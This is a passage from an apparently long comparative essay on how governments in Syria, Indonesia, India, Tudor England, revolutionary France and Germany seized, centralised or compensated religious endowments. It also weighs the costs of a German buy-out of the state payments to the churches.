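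The administration drew up an annual waqf budget, and its council could propose ways to invest surplus income. The mandate government also let land investors use waqf property as collateral for loans. Deguilhem concludes that the state had taken the founder's place, because it now decided how the property was used and who received the revenue.

The Harbor Fund could disappear in the same way. Suppose the government merges it with hundreds of other endowments under a Department of Endowments, without confiscating any shares. The shares stay endowed and still earn $400 million a year, but the money goes into a common budget. The residents must then compete for it with schools, hospitals and the department's own payroll, much as Alaska's dividend competes with other state spending.

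Central management can also help beneficiaries. A ministry with proper auditors may catch a manager who rents shops to relatives, and one large fund can repair a building that a small waqf could not afford to fix. The danger comes from combining management with the power to change a waqf's purpose, as Egypt did in 1953. The 1946 law had made managers accountable without giving the government the income.

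### Indonesia: moving land into a protected form

In 1960 Indonesia's president, Sukarno, launched a land reform that capped how much farmland a household could own. In districts with more than 400 people per square kilometer, the limit was 5 hectares of irrigated land or 6 of dry land. In districts with 251 to 400 people per square kilometer, the limits were 7.5 and 9 hectares, respectively. The state would take the surplus to give to landless peasants and pay the owner mostly in promissory notes.

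Islamic leaders had objected to limits on ownership, so the government exempted land held in waqfs for religious purposes, but not land held in family waqfs. An owner who wanted to keep land from the state therefore had to give up its income too.

Many landowners who were about to lose land gave it as waqf instead. An oral declaration to a cleric with one other person present was enough to make the gift, and some owners backdated theirs. An Islamic boarding school at Gontor in East Java, which had owned 25 hectares of rice fields, received about 240 more from such landowners.

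Bazzi, Koehler-Derrick and Marx (2019), in *The Institutional Foundations of Religious Politics*, used the density rule to measure how common this was. A farm of between 5 and 9 hectares was at risk in a district just above 400 people per square kilometer, but generally safe in one just below. If the threat of expropriation drove owners to create waqfs, waqf land should be more common above the line, and especially where there were many farms of that size. Four districts close to the line illustrate the method:

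| District | People per km², 1960 | Farms of 5–9 hectares | At risk? | Waqf share of zoned land, 2003 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sampang | 396 | 72 | No | 2.0% |
| Malang | 399 | 403 | No | 3.8% |
| Klungkung | 414 | 21 | Yes | 2.3% |
| Bogor | 415 | 297 | Yes | 9.2% |

Below the line, the district with many such farms has 1.8 percentage points more waqf land than the district with few. Above the line, the gap is 6.9 points. The difference, 5.1 points, is a rough measure of the effect of the threat of expropriation on waqf land.

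The full analysis covers 191 districts and about 55,000 villages, and controls for island and population density. For every 100 additional farms at risk, the waqf share of zoned land was 3.3 percentage points higher, compared with an average of 6.1 percent. Villages in districts with more farms at risk also had, on average, about three more mosques and 0.5 more Islamic boarding schools. New endowments did not differ in this way between 1920 and 1959. A gap opened in the 1960s and kept growing, perhaps because the new schools attracted more gifts and their graduates founded schools of their own.

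The reform itself collapsed. By 1965 the government had redistributed about 40 percent of the land it had targeted on Java and other densely populated islands, and 5 percent elsewhere. After a failed coup that September, mass violence against suspected leftists halted the program. By the end of the decade most owners who had lost land to the state had taken it back.

Owners who had given their land to a waqf generally could not recover it. They would have kept more wealth if they had let the state take the land and waited, although nobody could have known that in 1960. The waqf protected the land from the state, but this benefited the schools and mosques far more than the families who had sought protection.

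These institutions then survived another hostile government, that of General Suharto, who ruled from 1967 to 1998. He promoted personal piety but suppressed Islamist parties, which wanted a state based on Islamic law. Boarding schools with their own farmland had an income that did not depend on the government. When free elections returned, Islamist parties did better where the threat of expropriation had been greater. Each 100 additional farms at risk was associated with a 4.4 percentage point increase in their vote share between 1999 and 2014, when their average share was 15.4 percent. The difference had been much smaller in the elections of the 1950s. Districts with more farms at risk also adopted roughly twice as many regulations inspired by Islamic law as the average of 1.7.

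Residents of these districts were no more devout than other Indonesians by the survey's measures, such as prayer and fasting, but they were more likely to think a candidate's religion mattered. More local teachers also ran for office there. Bazzi and colleagues suggest the land made a greater difference to Islamists than to moderate Muslim organizations, which already had plenty of money.

The evidence that owners moved land into waqfs to escape expropriation is strong, because the change appears where and when the threat arose. The size of the later political effect is less certain, since only 58 districts lay above the density line and the estimates have wide margins of error. Attempts to separate the effect of each additional hectare of waqf land from everything else the reform might have changed deserve less confidence than the overall pattern, because the expropriation threat was a statistically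 weak predictor of waqf land.

The study also gives some support to the Egyptian reformers' economic complaint. Districts with more farms at risk had lower output per hectare, by about 11 percent for each 100 farms, although this estimate is imprecise. Their farms also used fewer machines. Waqf managers often kept sharecroppers on the land, and may have grown food for students instead of more profitable crops. The more threatened districts had no less night lighting, a crude measure of overall development. Waqf land gave beneficiaries a secure income but probably produced less than it could have.

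The political strength of Gontor's graduates gives its endowment a protection that most Egyptian waqfs lacked by the 1950s. The school's waqf board now manages nearly 18,000 hectares, and a government that wanted this land would face opposition from graduates, who have included a speaker of Indonesia's parliament. But beneficiaries who organize to defend an endowment can also use it to change the law for everyone else, which gives a wary government a reason to take control of endowments early.

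### India: waqfs without deeds

Many Indian mosques, graveyards and shrines have no deed. Indian courts and statutes long recognized them as "waqf by user", meaning that a community's prolonged religious use of a place was enough to make it a waqf. The rule protected old sites, but it also made boundaries hard to prove and led to disputes over land the government regarded as its own.

The state was already involved in waqf management. In an extract published by IslamicMarkets, Çizakça argues that India's Central Waqf Act of 1954 probably began a centralization drive like those elsewhere. State waqf boards now oversee the managers of individual waqfs.

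The Waqf (Amendment) Act, which parliament passed in April 2025, ended the creation of waqfs by user. Existing ones kept their status if they were already registered, unless the property was in dispute or belonged to the government. If the government claimed a property, the Act let a government official decide the claim, and the property would not count as a waqf until the official had reported. The Act also allowed non-Muslims to sit on waqf boards and required founders to show that they had practiced Islam for at least five years.

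Opponents challenged the Act as discrimination against Muslims. Six states supported the Act. Verdictum reports that counsel for one of them, Rajasthan, told the Supreme Court that waqf by user was not an Islamic principle and did not exist outside India. Counsel said Indian law had borrowed it from rules that give people rights over land after long possession. If this is right, a legislature could more easily abolish the doctrine without interfering with religion. But classical law accepted oral endowments, so the lack of a deed does not show that nobody founded a waqf.

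Supreme Court Observer's *Constitutionality of the Waqf (Amendment) Act, 2025* records that the government promised at an early hearing not to remove any property, including waqfs by user, from the waqf lists for the time being. On September 15, 2025, the court suspended parts of the Act but refused to suspend all of it. According to Business Standard's *SC defers pleas challenging Waqf Amendment Act validity to January 2027* (2026), the court barred officials from deciding whether disputed property was a waqf and ruled that property would keep its status during an inquiry. It suspended the five-year rule until states set out a way to apply it. The court also limited non-Muslims to four of the 20 seats on the central council and three of the 11 on each state board. The provision ending new waqfs by user remained in force.

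So did a requirement to register waqfs on a new government website called UMEED. In the critical column *UMEED portal and the crisis of trust*, Shrivastava reports that only 27 percent of India's roughly 872,000 waqf properties were registered, and that the site held just 1,083 deeds. Even if each deed belonged to a different registered property, more than 99 percent of registered properties would have no deed on the site. Some managers may have had deeds they didn't upload, but the figures suggest how much property could be at risk if officials or courts began to insist on founding documents, as the French administration did in Syria.

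Courts are also considering official supervision of the boards. In July 2026, the Supreme Court left in place restrictions that Kerala's High Court had imposed on the state's waqf board, but removed a requirement that the board work under the supervision of a senior civil servant, according to Hindustan Times' *Supreme Court refuses to stay Kerala HC curbs on Waqf Board* (2026).

The Supreme Court has not yet ruled on whether the 2025 Act is constitutional. On November 3, 2026, two judges told the parties to the five lead petitions and 135 others to complete their written arguments by December 31. The next hearing is due on January 21, 2027.

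## English monasteries, chantries and colleges in the Reformation

Between 1536 and 1548, the English crown took most religious endowments outright. The property then passed to private buyers, which made the seizure very hard to reverse. By 1548 the crown was justifying the seizure by calling the endowments' main purpose, prayer for the dead, a superstition, whereas governments in Egypt and Turkey took control of waqfs without calling prayer or charity a mistake.

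### What the endowments held and owed

Donors had been giving land to English monasteries for more than nine centuries, despite the mortmain statutes, which restricted such gifts. *The Long Dissolution* (Wabuda, 2023), a review of two recent histories, cites estimates that more than 800 religious houses owned between a quarter and a third of the productive land in England and Wales by 1530. These houses were home to nearly 2,000 nuns and just under 9,000 monks and friars (members of the preaching orders).

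In return for their land, these communities owed daily prayers for all Christians, living and dead. They also gave alms, but nobody knows how much. In his 1909 study of their finances, the historian Alexander Savine could count only the alms a house was legally bound to give, because only those were tax-deductible. *The Last Days of the Smaller Monasteries in England* (Jack, 1970) points out that this reveals little about what monks spent. Many houses also had obligations to lay people, including corrodies, which gave the holder food, lodging or other support, often in return for a lump sum.

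A chantry was a smaller endowment that paid a priest to say masses, usually forever, for the souls of the founder and other named people. Smaller gifts still paid for an obit (a yearly memorial service) or a lamp in a church. These donors were mainly buying prayers, as were the founders of Istanbul's cash waqfs.

Some of the priests did other work too. In the poor Herefordshire town of Ledbury, an endowed priest named Richard Wheeler kept a grammar school. According to an official certificate reproduced in Bosbury History Resource's *English Schools at the Reformation 1546-48*, townspeople earned money by boarding his pupils, and nearby farmers sold them food.

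"College" meant both a community of priests who served a church together and a teaching college at Oxford or Cambridge. The university colleges also prayed for their founders, so a law against endowed prayer could easily apply to them.

### From tax survey to seizure

In 1534 Parliament recognized Henry VIII as head of the English Church in place of the pope, and Henry decided to tax church income. The following year his chief minister, Thomas Cromwell, had commissioners record the income of every parish and religious house. Their survey, the *Valor Ecclesiasticus*, was the largest in England since the Domesday Book of 1086. Savine used it to estimate the monasteries' net income at roughly £135,000 a year, which was probably more than the crown's ordinary revenue.

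The survey also gave the government a list of monasteries and their incomes, much as registration later gave French officials in Syria a list of waqfs. Early in 1536 Parliament passed the *Act for the Dissolution of the Lesser Monasteries*, which gave Henry every house with a net income of £200 a year or less. The exchequer already had the figures, so the government needed no further inquiry.

The act's preamble accused small communities of "manifest sin, vicious, carnal and abominable living" and praised the great monasteries for keeping religion well. But the act selected houses for closure by their income, which is a poor test of vice, and the crown closed the great monasteries too within four years. Harriet Lyon, whose work Wabuda reviews, argues that Cromwell's agents twisted the evidence to fit the government's case.

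Many heads of monasteries offered Cromwell rewards for an exemption, and a delegation promised Queen Anne Boleyn large yearly sums for causes such as poor students and preachers if she could prevent the closures. She unsuccessfully urged Henry to convert the houses to better uses. The act let the king spare individual houses, and he spared some. Wertman (2020), in *Parliament Passes the Act for Dissolution of the Lesser Monasteries*, a blog post on Tudor history, puts the number closed in this first round at 243. Royal agents rented or sold the land, melted down the plate and bells, and stripped lead from the roofs.

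The act gave some protection to other people's property rights, but the dead had nobody to enforce their claim to prayers. Creditors could collect from the king. Tenants on customary terms kept their leases, and people who had bought corrodies kept those. Founders' heirs kept any rents the house had owed them, but they could not reclaim the land on the ground that the house had closed. The act also canceled suspicious leases and gifts that heads of houses had made in the previous year, presumably to move assets out of the crown's reach.

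Rebellion broke out in the north in late 1536, partly because of tensions over the many official inspections of the Church. The crown suppressed the friaries in 1538, and the larger monasteries surrendered one by one. An act of 1539 confirmed the king's title to every house that had surrendered or would do so later. It described the surrenders as free and voluntary, which is hard to believe because the government had executed or starved to death Carthusian monks who resisted its religious policy.

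The last monastery, Waltham Abbey, surrendered on March 23, 1540. *Henry VIII and the dissolution of the Secular Colleges* (1988) describes how the crown then pressed bishops into unfavorable exchanges in which they lost London houses and some of their best manors. A little of the monastic wealth returned to the Church. Henry created six bishoprics with former abbey churches as their cathedrals, and refounded eight cathedrals that monks had staffed, though with considerably less land than before.

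### The Chantries Acts of 1545 and 1547

By 1545 Henry needed money again, this time for war with France. Just before Christmas, Parliament passed a Chantries Act that accused the people running chantries of misusing their property and allowed the king to take any of them during his lifetime. Kitching (1970) argues in *Studies in the redistribution of collegiate and chantry property* that many members supported the act because it might reduce their taxes.

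Since early 1536, people had been taking chantry property for themselves without royal permission, and some chantries had closed through private sales, leases and expulsions of priests. The fall of the monasteries had made many people doubt that other religious endowments could last, which gave anyone with access to a chantry's land a reason to take it first. The 1545 act claimed the property of these chantries for the king as well.

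Henry still believed in prayers for the dead and arranged them for his own soul. He had closed few if any chantries under the act when he died in January 1547, and his power to take them ended with his death. Later that year, under the boy king Edward VI and his Protestant advisers, Parliament passed a new act. It condemned belief in purgatory, where souls were thought to suffer until prayers helped release them. The reformer Hugh Latimer had already argued in 1537 that pulling down monasteries implied that purgatory did not exist, since founding them had implied that it did.

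The English government could accept that a chantry's founder had owned the land and still take it, because it now considered the founder's purpose worthless. Some sultans, by contrast, disputed whether waqf founders had owned the land they gave.

The 1547 act promised to convert chantry wealth to "good and godly uses", such as grammar schools, the universities and poor relief. But when the government began selling chantry property in 1548, it said the money was for the king's expenses, especially fortifications. The preacher Thomas Lever complained in 1550 that the crown had neglected education and social needs, although he accepted in principle that the king could use wealth once spent on superstition.

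Where an endowment had several purposes, the act was meant to take only the religious part. If a craft guild collected £20 a year from a building and spent £3 of it on a memorial mass, the guild kept the building but owed the king £3 a year forever. As prices rose, the real value of this payment fell.

A traditional count, usually credited to the antiquary William Camden, gives 2,374 chantries and free chapels, but there is no agreed figure for their value to the crown. Kitching found that royal favorites received almost nothing in Yorkshire and Nottinghamshire, where the crown still leased out much of the land at the end of the century. This gives little support to some historians' view that courtiers grabbed most of the property. But few major buyers were interested in scattered plots so far from London, so the crown may have lost more to courtiers elsewhere.

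### Why the Oxford and Cambridge colleges survived

The 1545 act applied to colleges in general, so Henry could legally have taken the ones at Oxford and Cambridge. In the traditional story, Cambridge scholars saved them early in 1546 by appealing to Queen Katherine Parr, Henry's last wife, who changed his mind and persuaded him to found Trinity College as well. This story goes back to an 1884 history by J. B. Mullinger, a Cambridge librarian.

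Richard Rex, a historian at Cambridge, checked the story's sources and found that the dates did not fit. The table draws on his article *The University of Cambridge and the Chantries Act of 1545* (2022) and a summary by the University of Cambridge.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| Summer 1545 | Key parts of Henry's plan for new colleges are already in place |
| December 1545 | Parliament passes the Chantries Act |
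| January 16, 1546 | Henry's officials authorize letters to both universities about a survey of their colleges |
| January 26, 1546 | Henry decides to found Christ Church, Oxford, according to its later charter |
| February 13, 1546 | Cambridge writes to Henry and his secretary, William Paget |
| February 26, 1546 | Katherine Parr replies to a letter from Cambridge |
| November–December 1546 | Henry formally founds Christ Church and Trinity |

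Cambridge's colleges had a separate commission of three university insiders, while 24 commissions each surveyed several counties in the rest of the country. The Cambridge commission was appointed about a month before the university's first known lobbying. Rex credits this to friends of the university at court, who acted without being asked. Katherine's letter also reads like a report of a decision already made, assuring the scholars that Henry would "rather advance learning" than destroy their ancient institutions.

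Mullinger gave much of the credit to Thomas Smith, who he said was at court. But college accounts show that Smith was living at Queens' College, Cambridge, as its vice-president for most of that year.

The special commission is the strongest part of Rex's case. The January 26 date is weaker evidence because it comes from a charter issued in November, and Rex found no record of the decision in the surviving register of documents approved with the royal stamp. Still, the evidence makes a last-minute rescue by the queen very unlikely.

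Influence may still have mattered. Several of Henry's senior officials had close ties to Cambridge, and they had protected the university before its scholars knew they were in danger. Few chantries had supporters in such senior positions. Gontor's graduates in Indonesia could protect their school much as these officials protected Cambridge.

Not every university college survived. Henry absorbed two older Cambridge colleges, King's Hall and Michaelhouse, into Trinity. The others depended on his goodwill until influential people secured a legal exemption in the 1547 act, which explicitly covered the colleges of both universities, along with Eton and Winchester.

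### Pensions for monks, nuns and priests

The 1536 act promised a pension for life only to the head of each house, and implied that it would be larger for those who kept their house's valuables safe for the king. Other members could move to a larger monastery or leave religious life with "some convenient charity". The nuns of Wintney in Hampshire, for example, received £2 each and an escort to their new home.

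Most monks and nuns in the larger houses received pensions when the houses closed between 1538 and 1540. Friars generally received nothing, and neither did ordinary monks who had left a small house in 1536. These men could look for work as parish priests, but nuns could not, and the law also forbade them to marry until 1549. Many nuns had pensions too small to live on, and Wabuda notes that some pooled their money and lived together.

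Obtaining a pension could be expensive. Jack mentions five nuns who paid a total of £5 3s. 6d. in 1538 to secure their "modest pensions". That was just over £1 each, so a nun with a pension of £2 a year would have spent about half of her first year's income to get it. Many heads of houses, by contrast, received a small bonus because their pensions ran from July 2, 1536, before their monasteries had closed.

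The crown mostly paid the pensions it had promised, but not always on time. In a 1940 study of the arrears, the historian A. G. Dickens found that the government fell behind under Edward VI, when it was short of money. However, officials were still keeping a list of the pensioners in 1556.

Inflation did more lasting damage. The standard long-run index of English consumer prices, compiled by the economists Henry Phelps Brown and Sheila Hopkins in the 1950s, averages about 155 for the 1530s and 290 for the 1550s. A monk who received £5 a year throughout could buy only a little more than half as much with it in the 1550s as in the 1530s.

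Chantry priests received pensions as well. The 1547 act capped each pension at the priest's previous income and ended it if the king found him a better-paid post. The crown could afford to be fairly generous to people who were already drawing an income, because the pensions would end as they died. The people best able to complain received something, as they did when Egypt abolished family waqfs in 1952.

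### Schools on a fixed income

The 1547 act allowed commissioners to give a chantry's land permanently to its school, if the founder had required a school and the priest was still teaching. In practice, they usually kept the land for the crown and told the school to continue, with the crown paying the schoolmaster a fixed yearly sum.

The historian A. F. Leach attacked this policy in an article, "Edward VI: Spoiler of Schools". In *The Schools of Medieval England* (Leach, 1915), he complained that most people still credited Edward with founding schools that had existed long before him. He counted only a few that the king had given new endowments. Kitching concludes that, in the area he studied, the crown continued all the chantries' worthwhile work under stricter control.

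The disagreement is partly about timing. A school that received £10 a year from land before 1548 and £10 a year from the crown afterward might carry on for years before its pupils noticed any difference. But the crown's stipend was fixed, so it would buy less as prices rose, whereas rent from the land could have risen with them.

The Phelps Brown and Hopkins index rises from an average of about 200 in the 1540s to about 650 in the 1640s. After a century, the £10 stipend would therefore buy what about £3 had bought when it began:

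£10 × 200 / 650 ≈ £3.08

The stipend would have had to reach £32 10s to keep its original purchasing power, although prices had risen by an average of about 1.2 percent a year, which is low by modern standards. Some schools were still collecting their original Tudor stipends in the nineteenth century, so the crown had kept its promise for some 300 years while the payments lost most of their value.

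Schools that obtained land could do much better. In 1552 Edward's government gave a new grammar school in Birmingham a religious guild's former property, worth about £21 a year. The town grew into a great industrial city, and the land made the school's foundation one of the richest in England. Birmingham is an extreme case, and trustees elsewhere could waste land or let it too cheaply. But by the 1640s, even land that kept up with prices would have been worth more than three times as much as a fixed stipend that started at the same value.

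### Why Mary restored the religion but not the land

Mary I, a Catholic, became queen in 1553 and set about returning England to the pope's authority. Parliament agreed in 1554 to repeal the laws Henry had used to break with Rome. But in the same act it asked the pope's representative, Cardinal Reginald Pole, to let the new owners of church land keep it "without scruple of conscience".

The bishops and clergy of the province of Canterbury joined in this request. They acknowledged that church law obliged them to recover the Church's property, but thought recovery would be "difficult and almost impossible" because so many people had bought, exchanged and resold the land. They feared that trying would disturb the peace and endanger the reunion with Rome.

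Each sale of monastic land had given another person a reason to defend its seizure. A farmer who had bought a field at a fair price in 1550, perhaps from someone who had bought it from the crown, would lose his money if Mary returned the field to a monastery. To recover the land, the government would have had to buy back thousands of properties or confiscate them from people who had broken no law. Many of these owners were gentry on whom Mary depended to govern the counties.

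Religious sympathies did little to weaken this interest in keeping confiscated church property. Wabuda, summarizing Lyon's research, notes that many Catholics had taken a share of it themselves. They could welcome the return of the mass and still want to keep an abbey's farmland.

Mary could give back only the property the crown still held, and she reopened only a handful of religious houses. Her Protestant successor, Elizabeth I, closed them again after 1558. The national religion changed twice in little more than five years, yet most buyers of church land kept their titles throughout.

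Bayezid II had found it easier to reverse his father's seizure of waqfs, because the state had kept much of the property it took and only a few years had passed. Indonesia's landowners also recovered their land within a decade, once the peasants who had received it lost their political backing. A seizure is easiest to undo when the state still holds the property or its new owners are politically weak, and neither was true in England by 1554.

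These buyers may also have changed the English economy. *The Long-Run Impact of the Dissolution of the English Monasteries* (Heldring, Robinson and Vollmer, 2021) tests the idea that a freer market in land helped prepare England for industrialization. Monasteries could not sell their land, but relatively few old feudal tenures restricted how an owner could use it. Once the crown began selling this land, buyers could trade it and manage it for profit. Feudal tenures survived on much other land until the twentieth century.

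The study used the 1535 survey to identify parishes where monasteries had held property, and compared them with other parishes over the following three centuries. The parishes with former monastic land later had more gentry, more agricultural innovation, higher crop yields and a larger share of people working outside farming. They eventually became more industrialized.

This comparison is informative, but the crown did not choose the affected parishes at random. Monasteries had acquired their land over centuries, and some of it may have been better farmland or closer to streams that later powered mills. If so, part of the difference might have appeared without the Dissolution. The timing of the gentry's rise is easier to connect to the sales, because the land needed buyers.

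The higher crop yields in parishes with former monastic land and the lower farm output that Bazzi and colleagues found in Indonesia both suggest that land may become less productive when nobody can sell it. In England, the gains from lifting that restriction went first to the buyers. Many former nuns were still living on small, shrinking pensions, and schools that had lost their land could not share in its rising value.

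## State payments promised in exchange for church property in France and Germany

The English crown's pensions for monks and priests ended as the recipients died. France in 1789 and the German princes in 1803 took church endowments and promised to pay indefinitely for some of the work the endowments had supported. This was like a government taking the Harbor Fund's shares and promising residents the same income out of taxes.

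France stopped paying within five years, but most German states still pay. They budgeted a record total of €666 million for 2026, according to *Staatsleistungen der Länder an die Kirchen* (2026) by the Humanistische Union, a German civil rights group that campaigns against the payments.

### France breaks its promise

By fall 1789 the French state was close to bankruptcy, and the Church owned perhaps 6 to 10 percent of the country's land. On November 2 the National Assembly voted 568 to 346 to place all church property at the nation's disposal. In return, the nation would pay for worship, the clergy and poor relief. Every parish priest would receive at least 1,200 livres a year, plus a house and garden. Many had been living on a fixed stipend of 700 livres, so poorer priests had good reason to welcome the exchange.

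Some deputies denied that a body like the Church could own anything. In a speech printed in the newspaper Moniteur, a parish priest named Jallet argued that even the nation could not own church property, but that as sovereign it could decide how the property was used. He also wanted a quick decision, because the Assembly had abolished tithes in August and the tithe owners who paid many priests' stipends had announced that they would stop paying on January 1.

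In July 1790 the National Assembly passed the Civil Constitution of the Clergy, which redrew the dioceses, had citizens elect their bishops and priests, and set salaries ranging from 1,200 livres for a village priest to 50,000 for the bishop of Paris. The Assembly also abolished the fees that priests charged their parishioners, effective January 1791. From then on the clergy relied on the treasury for nearly all their income.

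The deputies tried to make the promise binding. The constitution of 1791 classed clergy salaries as part of the national debt and barred anyone from refusing or suspending the money to pay that debt "under any pretext". The minutes of August 16, 1791, published as Démeunier's *Adoption de l'article 4 du titre V de la Constitution*, show that a deputy named Anson had doubts about such rules. When another deputy proposed a constitutional limit on borrowing, Anson replied that every legislature had the same authority over finance and that this one could not bind the next.

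By then, no property backed the clergy's claim. The government was selling church land and had pledged it as security for a new paper currency, the assignat. In August 1792 a decree about a former convent, *Loi relative aux bâtimens occupés par les ci-devant Capucins de Bordeaux*, described this currency as a means of clearing the nation's debts and paying for war, and warned that delays in selling the property would harm the public. Holders of assignats could use them to buy the land, but priests had only their salaries, which the state paid in the same currency. A year after the decree, an assignat was worth less than a quarter of its face value.

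The clergy were also losing political support. About half of the parish priests refused to swear loyalty to the new order and lost their posts. The monarchy and the constitution both fell in August 1792, less than a year after the constitution took effect. Over the following two years, radicals closed most churches and pressed even priests who had sworn loyalty to resign. On September 18, 1794, the Convention, the republic's new assembly, ended all state payment for worship but kept some pensions for former clergy.

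The poor also suffered when the Convention took over the property of hospitals in July 1794, because many hospitals had relied on endowments. The Convention soon suspended sales of the property, and in 1796 the Directory returned what had not been sold.

### The Concordat of 1801

Napoleon Bonaparte wanted to end the conflict with the Church without reversing the land sales, and he did so through the Concordat of July 1801, an agreement with Pope Pius VII. In the text hosted by the news site Mediapart (2021), Article 13 commits the pope and his successors never to disturb the buyers of church property. In Article 14, the government promises bishops and parish priests a "suitable salary". Bishops also regained the use of unsold churches, but under Article 11 the state did not have to endow cathedral chapters or seminaries.

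Cardinal Pole had made a similar concession to English buyers in 1554 but obtained no salaries in return. Bonaparte had his own reasons to pay. The Conseil constitutionnel, France's constitutional court, quotes his adviser Portalis in its *Commentaire Décision n° 2012-297 QPC du 21 février 2013* (2013). Portalis argued that the state could have no hold over religious institutions it treated as strangers. In 1802 Bonaparte added rules that the pope had not agreed to, including one that required government permission to publish any papal document.

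The state also paid Protestant pastors and, from 1831, rabbis. If a Protestant church had income from its own property, the state deducted that income from the pastor's salary, which gave these churches little reason to build up endowments.

These salaries survived at least six changes of regime, as France went back and forth between empires, monarchies and republics. Parliament ended them by an ordinary vote in December 1905, after years of conflict between republicans and Catholics. The law declared that the republic "neither recognizes, pays nor subsidizes any religion". It gave older clergy pensions and younger ones a temporary allowance, but their successors received nothing, as in England.

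The law did not apply to Alsace and part of Lorraine, because Germany had annexed them in 1871. When France recovered the region in 1918, its government kept the clergy's salaries to avoid offending the inhabitants. A 1924 law continued them "provisionally". The Nazis abolished the arrangement after occupying the region in 1940, and France restored it in 1944, again provisionally. In 2013 a secularist association argued that paying pastors violated the constitution's principle of secularism, but the Conseil constitutionnel upheld the payments. The state still pays Catholic, Protestant and Jewish clergy in the three departments of Alsace-Moselle out of the national budget, on a scale like that of civil servants.

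### Germany keeps paying

France took the German lands west of the Rhine in the 1790s. In February 1803, representatives of the Holy Roman Empire compensated the princes who had lost territory there by giving them church lands. The settlement let rulers use monastic property for worship, schools and charity, and to relieve their own finances. In return, they had to permanently endow the remaining cathedrals and pay pensions to the displaced clergy.

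The rulers mostly gave the churches cash instead of property. Bavaria promised its bishops endowments of land in 1817, and Prussia agreed in 1821 to secure its payments on state forests, but neither did so. Other payments have different origins. Protestant princes had been taking church property since the Reformation and paid for churches that they headed. Württemberg absorbed its Protestant church's property in 1806.

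Prussia stopped paying once under the German Empire, in 1875, during Chancellor Otto von Bismarck's struggle with the Catholic Church. It suspended payments to Catholic dioceses until their clergy promised to obey the state's new church laws. Most refused, and parishioners supported them with donations. The Catholic Centre Party meanwhile became the largest in the national parliament, and Bismarck came to need its votes. Prussia resumed the payments in the 1880s, and in 1891 it agreed to hand over the roughly 16 million marks it had withheld.

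After the monarchies fell in 1918, the new republic separated church and state but did not cancel the payments. Article 138 of the Weimar constitution of 1919 required the states to buy out the payments, under principles that a national law would set. Article 173 kept them going until that law existed. Parliament never passed the law, and in 1929 Prussia instead signed a treaty with the Holy See that fixed the annual payment to its Catholic dioceses at 2.8 million Reichsmarks.

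The Nazi state persecuted many clergy but generally let the payments continue. In January 1939 Hitler told the Reichstag that the states were giving the churches about 85 million Reichsmarks a year, and threatened to end the arrangement if the churches remained hostile. Some state governments cut payments to pressure them. In annexed Austria the regime ended state support in 1939 and made the churches collect contributions from their members. In Alsace-Moselle it abolished the local system. Article 138 had never applied in either place, but this was probably not decisive, since the Nazis ignored plenty of constitutional law. Abolition was easier, however, where the regime was already replacing the entire legal order.

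West Germany copied Article 138 into its 1949 constitution, the Basic Law, where it remains in force. East Germany's first constitution repeated the order to buy out the payments. Its government paid reduced amounts, which it treated as voluntary grants. After reunification in 1990, the eastern states signed treaties with the churches that made the payments more secure.

Today every German state except Bremen and Hamburg pays. The amounts reflect old borders and bargains more than present need, as figures from Humanistische Union's *Staatsleistungen der Länder an die evangelische und katholische Kirche im Jahr 2026* (2026) show. Mecklenburg-Vorpommern budgets €76 per Protestant church member, compared with €13 in Bavaria. Protestant churches receive about 60 percent of the national total, although Germany has more Catholics.

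### What a buy-out would cost

Germany's state payments to the churches totaled €122 million in 1970, according to Humanistische Union's *Erneuter Anstieg der Staatsleistungen an die Kirchen auf 618 Millionen Euro*. They have since grown by about 3 percent a year, partly because the eastern states joined in 1990 and partly because they rise with civil servants' pay. That link has protected German churches from the erosion of England's fixed school stipends, but it also makes their claim more expensive to buy out.

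The governing coalition that took office in 2021 planned a buy-out but failed to pass one. Humanistische Union's *Staatsleistungen der Länder an die Kirchen* (2025) reports that the premiers of the paying states unanimously opposed the plan, and that the present government's coalition agreement does not mention the payments. The government apparently has no plans to act.

In April 2026 the far-right party Alternative for Germany (AfD) introduced its own federal bill. *Entwurf eines Gesetzes über die Grundsätze zur Ablösung der Staatsleistungen* (Peterka, Höchst and colleagues, 2026) proposes that states normally pay the churches 18.6 times the average annual payment over the previous five years. The federal government would cover half. States could take up to five years to pay, and would have to continue the old payments until they had paid in full.

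At the 2026 level of payments, the price would be about €12.4 billion:

€666 million × 18.6 ≈ €12.4 billion

The five-year average would lower this somewhat. Spread over five years, the states' half would add about €1.2 billion a year to the €666 million, almost tripling their annual bill. The savings would start only after most of the premiers who agreed to the deal had faced another election, so continuing to pay is cheaper in every budget a premier is likely to be responsible for.

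The bill also leaves a gap because it covers payments based on legal titles from before August 1919 but not those based on later church treaties. If courts decided that the treaties of the 1990s were the real basis for payments in eastern Germany, much of the money there would fall outside the buy-out.

The multiple itself is open to dispute. The AfD took 18.6 from a tax rule for valuing benefits that last forever. Humanistische Union reports that earlier discussions considered figures from 18.6 to 40. A standard formula shows why the range is so wide. If a payment *D* grows at rate *g*, investments earn *r*, and the payment has a chance *h* of ending in any year, its value today is roughly

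*V* = *D* / (*r* − *g* + *h*)

If investments earn 5 percent a year, payments grow by 3 percent a year and the churches see no danger of losing them, the payments are worth 50 times the annual amount, or about €33 billion. The churches should accept 18.6 times the annual amount only if they think the payments have at least a 3.4 percent chance of stopping each year. A more hostile government therefore lowers the price of a buy-out, because it makes the payments less certain.

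### The case for ending the payments

Critics point out that the constitution has required an end to the payments for more than a century. The states will have paid about €22.6 billion between 1949 and the end of 2026, and Humanistische Union argues that after so long they owe no final settlement. Johann-Albrecht Haupt, who compiles the group's figures, objects in its *Seit 99 Jahren uneingelöstes Versprechen* that the states spend more every year on alleged expropriations from some 200 years ago. He adds that nobody has ever drawn up an account of what the states owe.

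Taxpayers of every belief fund the payments, although less than 45 percent of residents now belong to either church, down from 72 percent in 1990. The churches could also manage without the money, since they received about €12.84 billion in church tax in 2025, according to Kathpress' *Leichtes Plus bei Kirchenbeitragseinnahmen in Deutschland*, or about 19 times the state payments. Humanistische Union estimates that a buy-out in 1990 would have saved the states €15.8 billion, but this appears to leave out the cost of the buy-out.

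The churches regard the payments as compensation for lost income. On this view, the total paid so far doesn't settle the debt, just as a century of rent doesn't make a tenant the owner of the house. Both churches have long said they would accept a buy-out at fair value. They also stress their work for the wider public, as Thuringia's churches did in August 2026 when they opposed AfD plans to cut the payments, according to ntv's *Kirchen stemmen sich gegen AfD-Vorstöße zu Staatsleistungen* (2026).

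The compensation argument is the better of the two, but nobody has matched today's payments to particular lost estates, so no one can tell whether €666 million is too much or too little. The public service argument could justify state support for churches, but not through these payments, because the churches may spend the money as they like and receive separate public funds for social and charitable work.

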